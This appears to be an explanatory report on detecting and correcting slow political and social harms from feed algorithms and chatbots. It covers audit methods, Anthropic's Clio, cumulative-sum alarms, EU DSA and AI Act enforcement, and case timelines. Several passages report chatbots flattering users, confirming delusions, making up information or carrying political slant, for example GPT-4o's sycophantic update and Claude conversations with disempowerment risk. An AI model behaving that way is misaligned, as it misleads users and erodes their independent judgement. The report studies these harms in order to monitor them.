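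The standard comparison works worst when an effect grows slowly. Suppose a chatbot raises political hostility by 1 point in its first month and by a total of 2 points by its second. Region A gets it in January and region B in February. Between January and February, hostility rises by 1 point in both regions, in B because the chatbot has just launched and in A because its effect is still growing. An analyst who uses A as the comparison for B would conclude that the launch in B had no effect.

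*Comparative Evaluation of Difference in Differences Methods for Staggered Adoption Interventions* (Ulloa-Pérez, Bair and colleagues, 2025) reviews methods that avoid this error. One is to compare places that have the feature only with places that do not have it yet. *Community Fact-Checks Do Not Break Follower Loyalty* (2025) similarly compares posts on X that displayed a fact-check with posts that had not yet received one. This approach works only while some places still lack the feature, so a launch spread over three months cannot reveal an effect that takes two years to appear.

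### Test accounts, browser extensions and donated data

Outsiders cannot assign people to a company's holdout, but they can record what the system shows. According to *Effects of Algorithmic Trend Promotion* (2023), researchers usually audit platforms either with bot accounts or by working with the company. Bot accounts are easy to control, so a researcher can create two that differ only in the politics of the accounts they follow. Any consistent difference in what the two are shown must then come from the accounts they follow. But a bot account has no friends or real history, and because it has no opinions, it cannot be used to measure whether the system changes them.

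Real users' feeds give a more realistic picture. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* compared each Twitter user's algorithmic feed with the same user's chronological feed. The researchers measured an account's amplification by subtracting the number of its tweets in users' chronological feeds from the number in their algorithmic feeds. Elon Musk's account had the highest amplification by a wide margin, while news outlets were much more prominent in the chronological feeds. Repeating this count every week could reveal a shift in what the algorithm promotes long before any survey showed a shift in opinion.

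To see real feeds, researchers need users to install a browser extension or donate their data. In the X experiment, only 784 of the 6,043 people who finished the first survey ran the extension, as did only 599 of the 4,965 who finished the last survey. People who agree may be less worried about privacy than others and may use social media differently.

A browser extension can also change a feed, as in the reranking experiments. Stray and colleagues' extension recorded 196 million posts and comments that participants saw, along with 84 million actions such as likes and shares, though only on desktop computers.

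### Tests in real users' accounts

Chatbot audits involve a similar choice between convenience and realism, since most use the programming interface (API) instead of the consumer product. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026), a study of health questions, points out that companies do not document all of the product's settings and that researchers can only partly reproduce them through the API. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) extends the concern from particular behaviours, such as reinforcing delusions, to benchmark scores in general.

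An API test usually has no user history, so it cannot detect a slant that depends on who is asking. The Princeton audit of ChatGPT avoided this problem by using people's own accounts. Participants described their politics separately to the researchers, who never passed this on to ChatGPT. According to the CITP Blog, participants read every answer before sharing it and could hide any part.

Repeating each question in the same memory setting was essential because answers vary even when the setting stays the same. Suppose two answers without memory differ by 0.5 points of slant on average, while an answer with memory and one without differ by 0.6. Only the extra 0.1 points can come from memory. Auditors who asked each question only once with memory and once without would have attributed the full 0.6 points to memory.

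This method measures personalization well, but it is expensive and shows only what happens when people ask the researchers' questions. Copying questions into a chatbot by hand is slower, and the company may update the model before the audit is finished. Kirgis and colleagues note that researchers had the same difficulty with social media algorithms, which also change during a study.

### Clio and the analysis of real conversations

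AI companies can see what people ask their models, but reading private conversations to look for social harm would itself be harmful. To address this, Anthropic built Clio, a tool that uses its Claude models to summarize conversations in bulk (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024). A model first extracts features of each conversation, such as its topic, leaving out private details. Software then groups similar conversations, and a model writes a title and summary for each group. Clio discards groups that contain too few people or conversations, and another model removes any summary that still contains private information.

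Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics. It recovered the categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. In a check of 5,000 real conversations, no private information remained in the final groups. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a company could afford to do it every week.

Clio groups whatever it finds, so it can reveal patterns that nobody thought to test for. Anthropic used it this way on conversations about politics and voting before the 2024 US elections. Most of the election-related activity that the company removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules forbid. But Anthropic was searching for misuse, so it might not have found a slant in Claude's answers to voters who followed the rules.

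Clio has limits that better software would not remove. It analyses conversations but has no data on what people do afterwards, and it misses rare events because it looks for patterns across many people. Hiding small groups protects privacy but may also hide a problem that affects a small community. Tamkin and colleagues say Clio cannot prove that a behaviour is absent. The privacy protections may also be incomplete. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies how someone could extract private information from summaries like Clio's. For safety investigations, Anthropic switches off some of the protections so that authorized staff can trace results to individual accounts.

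### How often conversations put users' judgement at risk

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Clio to study 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for *disempowerment potential*, the risk that a conversation would give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgements or lead them to act against their own values. In severe cases of the first kind, for example, Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information.

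| What the study measured | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe risk of distorted beliefs | 0.076% (about 1 in 1,300) |
| Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% (about 1 in 2,100) |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% (about 1 in 5,600) |
| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute personal crisis | About 1 in 300 |

Moderate or severe risk of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about society and culture, and under 1% of those about software. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at the rate they found, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe risk of distorted beliefs.

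These figures are less certain than their decimal places suggest, and Sharma and colleagues warn against treating them as precise. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the conversations on a four-level scale, and in a test over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a person's. That is a lenient standard, because "moderate" is within one level of every rating except "none". Severe cases are also so rare that a few mistakes would change the rate considerably. If the model wrongly rated just one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would make up about two thirds of the 0.076%.

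Other errors lower the estimates. The first filter discarded about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept. Sharma and colleagues also examined each conversation on its own, so they missed anyone who regretted a decision but never told Claude. They therefore think their estimates of actual harm are probably too low.

To look for a trend, the study examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe risks became more common, rising sharply around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released two new models. But the overall increase was gradual, and the mix of people giving ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. The study does not attribute the rise to any one cause.

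Users gave conversations with these risks a thumbs-up more often than average, even when there were signs that the user had adopted false beliefs. A company that watched only its approval ratings would therefore mistake such a problem for an improvement.

### A running alarm

A monitor with a weekly indicator has to decide when a rise is more than chance. Waiting for one extreme week is inefficient, because a slow effect moves every week a little and no week very much. A *cumulative sum chart*, a method from factory quality control, adds up the small excesses:

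S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + z(t) − k)

Here z(t) is how far this week's indicator lies above its usual level, divided by its usual week-to-week standard deviation. Subtracting the allowance k every week keeps ordinary ups and downs from accumulating, and S never falls below zero. The monitor raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h.

If the indicator rises by 0.5 SD and stays there, with k = 0.25 and h = 5, S grows by an average of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 a week. At that rate, it would reach the threshold of 5 in about 20 weeks. The actual average is a little shorter, about 17 weeks by a standard approximation, because random fluctuations can push S over the threshold early but cannot take it below zero.

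A lower threshold gives an earlier warning but more false alarms. With k still at 0.25, the same approximation gives these averages:

| Threshold h | Weeks to detect a shift of 0.5 SD | Weeks between false alarms if nothing has changed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 40 |
| 5 | 17 | 142 |
| 8 | 29 | 738 |

Checking each week separately, with the same rate of one false alarm every 142 weeks, would take about 40 weeks to detect the shift. The advantage shrinks with many indicators. With 20 independent indicators and h = 5, a false alarm would occur about every seven weeks. False alarms would also be more frequent if one week's news affected the next week's figures, as it often does in politics.

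The SD in "0.5 SD" is that of the weekly average, which is far smaller than the SD among individuals. If 1,000 people answer a question each week and only sampling error moves the average, its weekly SD is about 0.03 of the SD among individuals. Half of that is about 0.016 on the scale used for the feed experiments, so the alarm can detect very small changes as long as the mix of people answering stays the same.

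An alarm shows that something has changed but not why. Hostility towards the other party might rise because of a new ranking algorithm, an approaching election or a scandal. The rise in Anthropic's figures in mid-2025 would probably have set off such an alarm, but several explanations would still have been possible. If z(t) is the difference between users with the feature and a holdout, an event that affects both groups equally cancels out. Even then, a feature may influence people more during a campaign than afterwards, and *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) notes that such seasonal differences can look like users gradually adapting to a product.

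### Which indicator for which mechanism

An early indicator is useful only if it changes when the harm does. In the table below, "validated" means a randomized experiment changed the indicator and people's attitudes changed with it. "Partly" means researchers have measured the indicator, but its link to lasting harm is uncertain. "Proposal" means the indicator is inferred from how the mechanism works and still needs testing as a warning sign.

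| Mechanism | Early indicator | Instrument | Comparison group | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement-based ranking | Share of hostile political posts in the feed | Browser extension | The same user's chronological feed | Validated on X in a ten-day experiment |
| Lasting influence through followed accounts | New follows of political activists | Holdout and repeated surveys | New users assigned to a chronological feed | Partly: follows and opinions moved together in one experiment |
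| Latent slant | One-sided answers to a fixed set of questions | Weekly tests in the consumer product | The same product's earlier answers | Partly: effect on readers untested in the audits |
| Sycophancy | How far answers change with the user's stated opinion | Paired test accounts | An account stating the opposite opinion | Partly: experiments disagree about the effect on opinions |
| Personalization | Slant towards the user's own party | Real users' accounts | The same account with memory off | Partly: effect on opinions unknown |
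| Reinforced delusions | Share of conversations that confirm false beliefs | Conversation analysis | Users randomly kept on the previous model | Partly: ratings checked against people's, outcomes mostly unseen |
| Side effects of tuning | Extreme answers on unrelated subjects | Fixed questions before release | The model before tuning | Proposal |
| Automated government decisions | Share of flags that reviewers or courts overturn | Case records and a random audit | Randomly selected cases and people just below the cut-off | Proposal |
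| Homogenization | Effective number of ideas among many writers | Repeated writing tasks without AI | People randomly denied the assistant | Proposal |
| Feedback loops | Loss of rare ideas between model versions | Fixed prompts and dated text archives | A model trained only on older human text | Proposal |

A validated indicator may stop working once a company tries to improve it, because it then becomes another proxy objective. A participant in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop gave the example that past experiments might show that people who are more active after 7 days are also more active after 60. If a team then sends everyone a notification every seventh day, it will raise activity at 7 days without necessarily affecting activity at 60. Similarly, a company could train its classifier for hostile posts to give lower scores, or its users could learn to phrase insults politely. Monitors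 can reduce this risk by keeping some questions secret and occasionally surveying people directly.

### When monitoring fails

Once nearly everyone uses a product, researchers may have no good comparison group, because the remaining non-users have chosen to avoid it and probably differ in other ways. Researchers can pay a random group to stop, but that measures the effect of stopping, which may be zero even if starting had a large effect. A company can still compare versions of the product, for instance by giving random groups more or less personalization. This measures the effect of the extra personalization, but not the effect of the product as a whole.

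Silent updates can make it impossible to tell which change to a product caused a harm. Sigerson and colleagues point out that many long experiments test a product that keeps changing, and that an algorithm can change just by learning from new data. After two years, a holdout may show only the combined effect of hundreds of changes. Asking a chatbot the same questions each week, and storing the answers with their dates, at least shows when its behaviour changed. If another AI model rates the answers, it may change too, so the monitor should regularly have it rate a set of old answers again, because any change in those scores must come from the rater.

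The hardest effects to measure are those that reach people who do not use the product, such as harsher campaigning by political parties. Suppose a ranking change raises hostility by 0.04 SD through people's own feeds and by another 0.06 SD through the behaviour of parties and newspapers. A comparison of individual users would measure only the 0.04 SD.

Assigning whole towns or regions to different versions of an AI system captures more of the total effect, because people in the same place share much of their politics. It also requires a far larger trial, because neighbours resemble one another, so each additional person in a town adds less information. If 1,000 people in each town take part and 1% of the variation in opinion is between towns, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + 999 × 0.01, or about 11. Detecting an effect of 0.03 SD would then take about 190,000 people per group,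 spread across some 190 towns, before any saving from repeated surveys. A trial of this size would still not detect nationwide effects, such as a party changing its message for the whole country.

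## Who monitors, and whether warnings lead to correction

Those who detect a harm may be unwilling or unable to correct it. The company that runs a system usually has the best data and can change the system quickly, but its revenue may depend on leaving the system as it is. Outside researchers have less data and cannot require changes. Regulators can sometimes compel a change, most clearly in the European Union (EU), but they work slowly and have mainly punished failings that are easier to prove than a shift in political opinion.

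### What EU law requires of large services

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) makes companies responsible for being the first to check their own services for harm. Its strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* counts 28 such services as of August 2026.

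Article 34 requires these companies to assess the "systemic risks" posed by a service's design, algorithms or use. These risks include "actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes" (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The duty therefore covers unintended harm. Article 35 requires companies to reduce the risks they find, and an outside auditor checks their work every year. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can order changes, accept binding promises or fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

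On 31 August 2026, ChatGPT became the first chatbot covered by these rules. According to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*, it counts as a search engine because it can search the web, a function that OpenAI reports has about 159.1 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* says OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply.

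In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) say the assessment should cover how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites its sources. That would include its reliance on partisan sites that pose as local newspapers. It is less clear whether the duties extend to conversations in which ChatGPT doesn't search the web, where a slant from training could also appear. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could count as a "related system", which the law also covers.

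The Commission has imposed three fines under the DSA, none of them for an effect on public opinion or debate. It fined X €120 million in December 2025 over misleading verification badges, a poor advertisement archive and restrictions on researchers. In 2026 it fined two online marketplaces, Temu (€200 million) and AliExpress (€550 million), for failing to properly address the risk of illegal and unsafe products (Jahangir (2026), in *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine*).

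One likely reason is that such effects are hard to prove. *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that testers bought phone chargers and baby toys from Temu, and many of them failed safety tests. The Commission could then show that Temu had underestimated the danger. It has no equally simple test of whether a company has underestimated its effect on civic discourse.

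Recommendation algorithms have begun to attract attention too. In November 2026, the European Commission (2026) announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had broken the DSA, and Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) reported that the EU wanted changes to the app's main feed.

A company that is required to assess risks can report the same risk every year without correcting it. Meta listed scam advertising as a risk in each of its first four annual reports on Facebook and Instagram, and the risk stayed much the same, according to Help Net Security's *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads* (2026). In December 2026 the Commission announced a preliminary finding against Meta. The company rejects the finding and says it removed more than 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone complained. Scams are deliberate fraud,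 but a company could just as easily report polarization as a risk every year without correcting it.

### Researchers' right to data

Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two ways to obtain data for studying systemic risks. They can ask a platform for public data, such as posts and like counts, under Article 40(12), and the platform decides whether the researchers qualify. They can also apply to a national regulator for non-public data under Article 40(4), which has been in force since October 2025.

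X accepted only 4.7% of requests under the first route (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026, *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*). The access it did offer was equivalent to what any customer could buy for $5,000 a month (Marsh and Seiling, 2026, *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*). X had turned down researchers who couldn't prove they would use the data only to study systemic risks. The Commission rejected that standard and ruled that taking more than two months over a request was an undue delay. It also said that qualifying researchers may collect public posts automatically without asking the platform (netzpolitik.org, *Digital Services Act*).

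Researchers can also sue. Democracy Reporting International, a nonprofit, first sued X for data to study Germany's elections, but lost because it had filed too late. On 17 February 2026, a Berlin court ordered X to give it free access to public posts until 30 June, for research ahead of Hungary's elections. The order came in time to be useful, but a group that has to sue twice for such access cannot easily monitor a platform every week.

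Getting private data takes more steps. Matheson's *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act*, a law firm's guide, describes an initial assessment, a full assessment, a formal request to the company, possible amendments and mediation, and continued supervision after the researcher gets the data. Ireland's regulator handles most cases because most of the large services have their EU base there. When Matheson wrote in 2026, the regulator had not yet used its power to demand data and had reportedly rejected one application. By September, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine, the research group AlgorithmWatch was using Article 40(4) to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites.

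Even good access to platform data leaves gaps. Stravato Emes (2026), in *Why Better Platform Data Won't Show Regulators What They Need to See*, cites research in which the official data tools omitted about half of what users saw on Instagram's Explore page and a quarter of the videos in TikTok's main feed. She also argues that platform data can show what a system did but not how it affected people. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act does not oblige a company to run the experiments that could measure those effects.

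### TikTok and Romania's annulled election

The DSA's best-known election case concerns Romania's 2024 presidential election. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate whom few had expected to do well, won the first round on 24 November. Dumitrescu's *TikTok risks fine worth 6% of global turnover* reports that Romanian authorities sent the Commission documents describing large, bot-amplified disinformation campaigns on TikTok. Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the result in December, and on 17 December the Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok.

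Any such campaign would have been deliberate, but the Commission is examining whether TikTok properly assessed and reduced the risk that its recommendation system would spread the material. Gândul's *TikTok riscă o amendă uriașă după alegerile prezidențiale din România* reports that the Commission is also examining the company's rules on political advertising and whether it took account of local conditions and language.

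TikTok later reported that a network of 27,217 accounts, operating through a fake-engagement provider, had tried to promote Georgescu and the AUR party in comments (Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections* (2026)). It had also told the Commission that it found no evidence of a coordinated Russian campaign for Georgescu, according to a US congressional report described in Dima's *Comisia Europeană* (2026). Both statements can be true, since anyone can buy fake engagement, but neither shows how many votes changed.

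The investigation led to some changes before any ruling. TikTok promised better labelling of political accounts and 120 more experts for the repeat election in May 2025, and the Commission ordered TikTok to preserve data from both elections, according to HotNews.ro's *Comisia Europeană continuă să „adune date” privind interferența TikTok în alegerile anulate*. But nearly two years after the case opened, the Commission had not reached a decision. Two Romanian members of the European Parliament called its pace "unacceptably slow".

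The Commission generally answers this criticism by saying that its decisions have to survive in court and that it wants better services, not fines for their own sake, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. It had just closed another case after Meta promised to make illegal content easier to report. Negotiation can work well for fixing a reporting form, but it is too slow to address problems during an election. By the time of a ruling, TikTok's recommendation system may also have changed so much that the findings no longer describe it.

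### What counts as an incident under the AI Act

Much of the EU's AI Act concerns the AI systems and models behind the services that the Digital Services Act regulates. The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", a term that includes foreseeable negative effects on "society as a whole". That definition is broad enough to cover political and cultural harm.

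The Act's voluntary code of practice, from July 2025, is more specific. Signatories must always assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks. Harmful manipulation means the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour through methods such as persuasion and deception. This definition covers a dangerously persuasive model more clearly than one that leans left because of its training data.

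Companies must also report "serious incidents". The Act defines these as incidents or malfunctions that lead, directly or indirectly, to at least one of four outcomes:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A benefits model that illegally discriminated by nationality might qualify under the third. A chatbot that gradually moved public opinion by 0.1 standard deviations probably would not. The shift would have no date, no identifiable victim and perhaps no malfunction behind it, and slanted answers are not in themselves a breach of fundamental rights. The code's deadlines for a first report range from 2 to 15 days after the company learns that its model was involved. For a slow effect, nobody could say when that period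 should begin.

### The United States and the United Kingdom

American law imposes no general duty on platforms or chatbot companies to assess their effects on public debate. The federal order on "woke AI" covers only what the government buys. California's law on frontier AI, signed in September 2025, requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but it defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A gradual change in opinion could hardly meet that definition.

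In July 2023, seven AI companies voluntarily promised the White House that outside experts would help test their models before release, and that the tests would cover weapons, cyberattacks, and societal risks such as bias and discrimination. They did not promise to measure political or cultural change. Tests before release cannot detect effects that build up through use. An auditor who checks whether a company follows its own safety policy will look at societal effects only if the policy mentions them.

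The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires platforms to assess risks from illegal content and risks to children, and the regulator Ofcom can fine those that fail to do so. The Act has no equivalent of the DSA's duty on civic discourse. A 2025 law lets ministers give researchers a right of access to data. The government's AI Security Institute has studied how well chatbots can change political opinions, but it depends on companies' cooperation and cannot make them change a product.

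### Incident databases

Public databases of AI incidents rely heavily on news reports, so they favour events that are sudden and easy to describe. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite two entries from the best known, the AI Incident Database, including a fake video from March 2022 in which Ukraine's president appeared to call for surrender. The video was easy to report because it had a date, a victim and a clip that journalists could show.

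The other concerns YouTube, which recommended videos about election fraud far more often to people who already doubted the 2020 US result. No single recommendation would have made the news, so the pattern was recorded as an incident only because researchers had measured it. A database of this kind is therefore a poor way to discover slow harms.

Counting the entries in a database of harms can also be misleading. Suppose the database captures 90% of sudden harms but only 5% of slow ones. If 100 sudden harms and 200 slow ones occur, it will contain 90 sudden harms and 10 slow ones. Slow harms will appear one-ninth as common as sudden ones, although they are twice as common.

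### How long correction took

For six of the best-documented cases, it is possible to compare the first known warning with the date on which someone acted.

| Case | Launch | First known warning | Public disclosure | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's "meaningful interactions" ranking | January 2018 | Summer 2018: users say their feeds are worse | 2021, through leaked documents | Spring 2020, for politics and health only |
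| GPT-4o's flattering update | 24 April 2025 | Before release: testers feel something is off | Within days | 28–29 April 2025 |
| Gemini's pictures of people | Early February 2024 | None known before launch | Within three weeks, by users | Withdrawn after about three weeks |
| Grok's antisemitic posts | 7 July 2025 | None known before launch | 8 July 2025 | After 16 hours |
| Dutch childcare benefit model | April 2013 | 2013: deputy ombudsman questions the use of citizenship | By 2019, in the press | November 2019 |
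| Robodebt | July 2015 | By 2017: ombudsman investigates | By 2017 | November 2019 |

The three chatbot and image failures ended within hours, days or weeks. Anyone could see what was wrong with a picture of a Black Nazi soldier, and each company could easily undo its change. The other three failures lasted for years after the first warning. Facebook would have lost some engagement by reversing course, and the Dutch and Australian governments would have had to give up checks or savings and admit a mistake.

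In these cases, harm persisted mainly because people with authority did not act on warnings, but some of the warnings were weak. Users' dislike of a new feed does not show that it damages politics, and the Dutch deputy ombudsman concluded that the rules did not discriminate by design. Publicity helped in several cases but was not always necessary or sufficient. Facebook made its partial correction before the leak, and Robodebt continued for more than two years after it became public.

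Harms that nobody has noticed have no warning date, so the table cannot show how often harm persists because nobody sees it. The tilt of Twitter's algorithm towards the mainstream right, for example, became public only in 2021, five years after the algorithm's launch, and might never have been discovered if the company had not kept a holdout group.

Amsterdam's Smart Check is an encouraging exception. The city had set its goals for the pilot in advance, and the official who received the disappointing results had the power to stop the project and did so.

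### Objections to monitoring

Reading people's political conversations is surveillance, even if the reader only wants to know whether a chatbot is biased. People who suspect someone is watching may avoid controversial subjects, so the monitoring could itself narrow debate. Tools such as Clio reduce the danger by summarizing conversations in bulk, but users still have to trust the company that runs them.

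EU privacy law gives political opinions special protection. *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), from the EDPB, the board of EU data protection authorities, says that a company that identifies systemic risks will probably have to carry out a formal privacy assessment, and that a platform should stop profiling users who choose a feed that isn't based on profiling. This protects those users, but it also prevents anyone from using their behaviour to estimate whether their politics are changing. Researchers would have to ask them directly, with their consent.

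Whoever defines distortion gains power over public opinion. For example, a regulator that decided how many conservative posts a balanced feed should contain would be shaping politics. Private companies already have some of this power. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues warn that the few people who write a model's rules can influence how every government that uses it reasons about sensitive subjects.

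Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee accuse the Commission of pressing platforms to censor political speech, and in January 2026 they published its decision against X as proof. Marsh and Seiling reply that the decision's section on researchers concerned access to posts that were already public. Thomas Regnier, the Commission's spokesman, says it does not mind who wins an election as long as the result reflects citizens' choice. These are good answers to the charge about the X fine, but they are less convincing about Article 34, because someone still has to decide what counts as a negative effect on civic discourse.

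Secrecy makes the Commission harder to defend. It refused to release its decision on X, partly because publication "could jeopardize the willingness of undertakings to cooperate" (Alaphilippe, 2026, *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X*). It also presumes that the evidence it collects should stay confidential (Fabbri, 2026, *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*). As a result, the public first read the decision in a version that the Commission's opponents published.

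Companies have reason to avoid studying the harm their systems cause, because the findings can be used as evidence against them. Much of the case against Facebook's ranking change came from its own internal research, and the Commission now cites Meta's risk reports to argue that the company knew about scam ads.

An example with invented figures shows the incentive. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a feature does serious harm, and a company faces a €100 million fine if anyone proves it. Without an internal study, outsiders would prove an existing harm 10% of the time, so the expected fine is €2 million. With a study on file, they would prove it 50% of the time, and the expected fine rises to €10 million unless the company fixes the problem. A company that does not want to fix anything therefore lowers its expected fine by €8 million if it skips the study. A separate penalty of more than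 €8 million for failing to investigate would remove that advantage. The Temu and AliExpress fines work this way, because they punish poor risk assessments. But a company can still investigate in a way that is unlikely to find much.

### Proposed safeguards

Several proposals aim to make action depend less on the goodwill of whoever receives a warning. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues suggest that public institutions agree in advance which uses of AI require which protections. For example, if a court that used AI for research memos began using it for bail recommendations, it would automatically have to tell the people affected, keep full records, give a human official the final say and allow appeals. The same approach could work for a platform. Before anyone knew how much engagement a ranking change would bring in, the platform could commit to withdrawing it if hostility rose by a set amount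 compared with a holdout group.

They also want tests that cover more than single answers, such as measuring whether opinions in a simulated public become less varied as more people use the same model. Such tests could give an early warning, but simulated people may not change their minds the way real people do. Public bodies could also run several models side by side and compare their answers, which would reveal a slant in one model but not a slant they all share.

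The law could limit a regulator's power over opinion by letting it judge only whether a company measured its effects properly and published the results, not what political balance is correct. If the regulator published its own decisions promptly, people could check that it kept to that limit. However, a company could still measure a harm honestly, publish the results and change nothing, as long as the public did not object.

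Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues propose standard records for automated government decisions, showing what information a system used, which version was running and which sources it consulted, that auditors can search across many cases. With such records, a Dutch family could have learned why officials had selected its claim, and an auditor could have seen that the selected families were disproportionately poor or foreign. The records would also be a large new store of sensitive information. The Dutch benefits office passed its risk scores to fraud investigators, so rules on who may see the records, and for what purpose, would need to be in place before collection begins.
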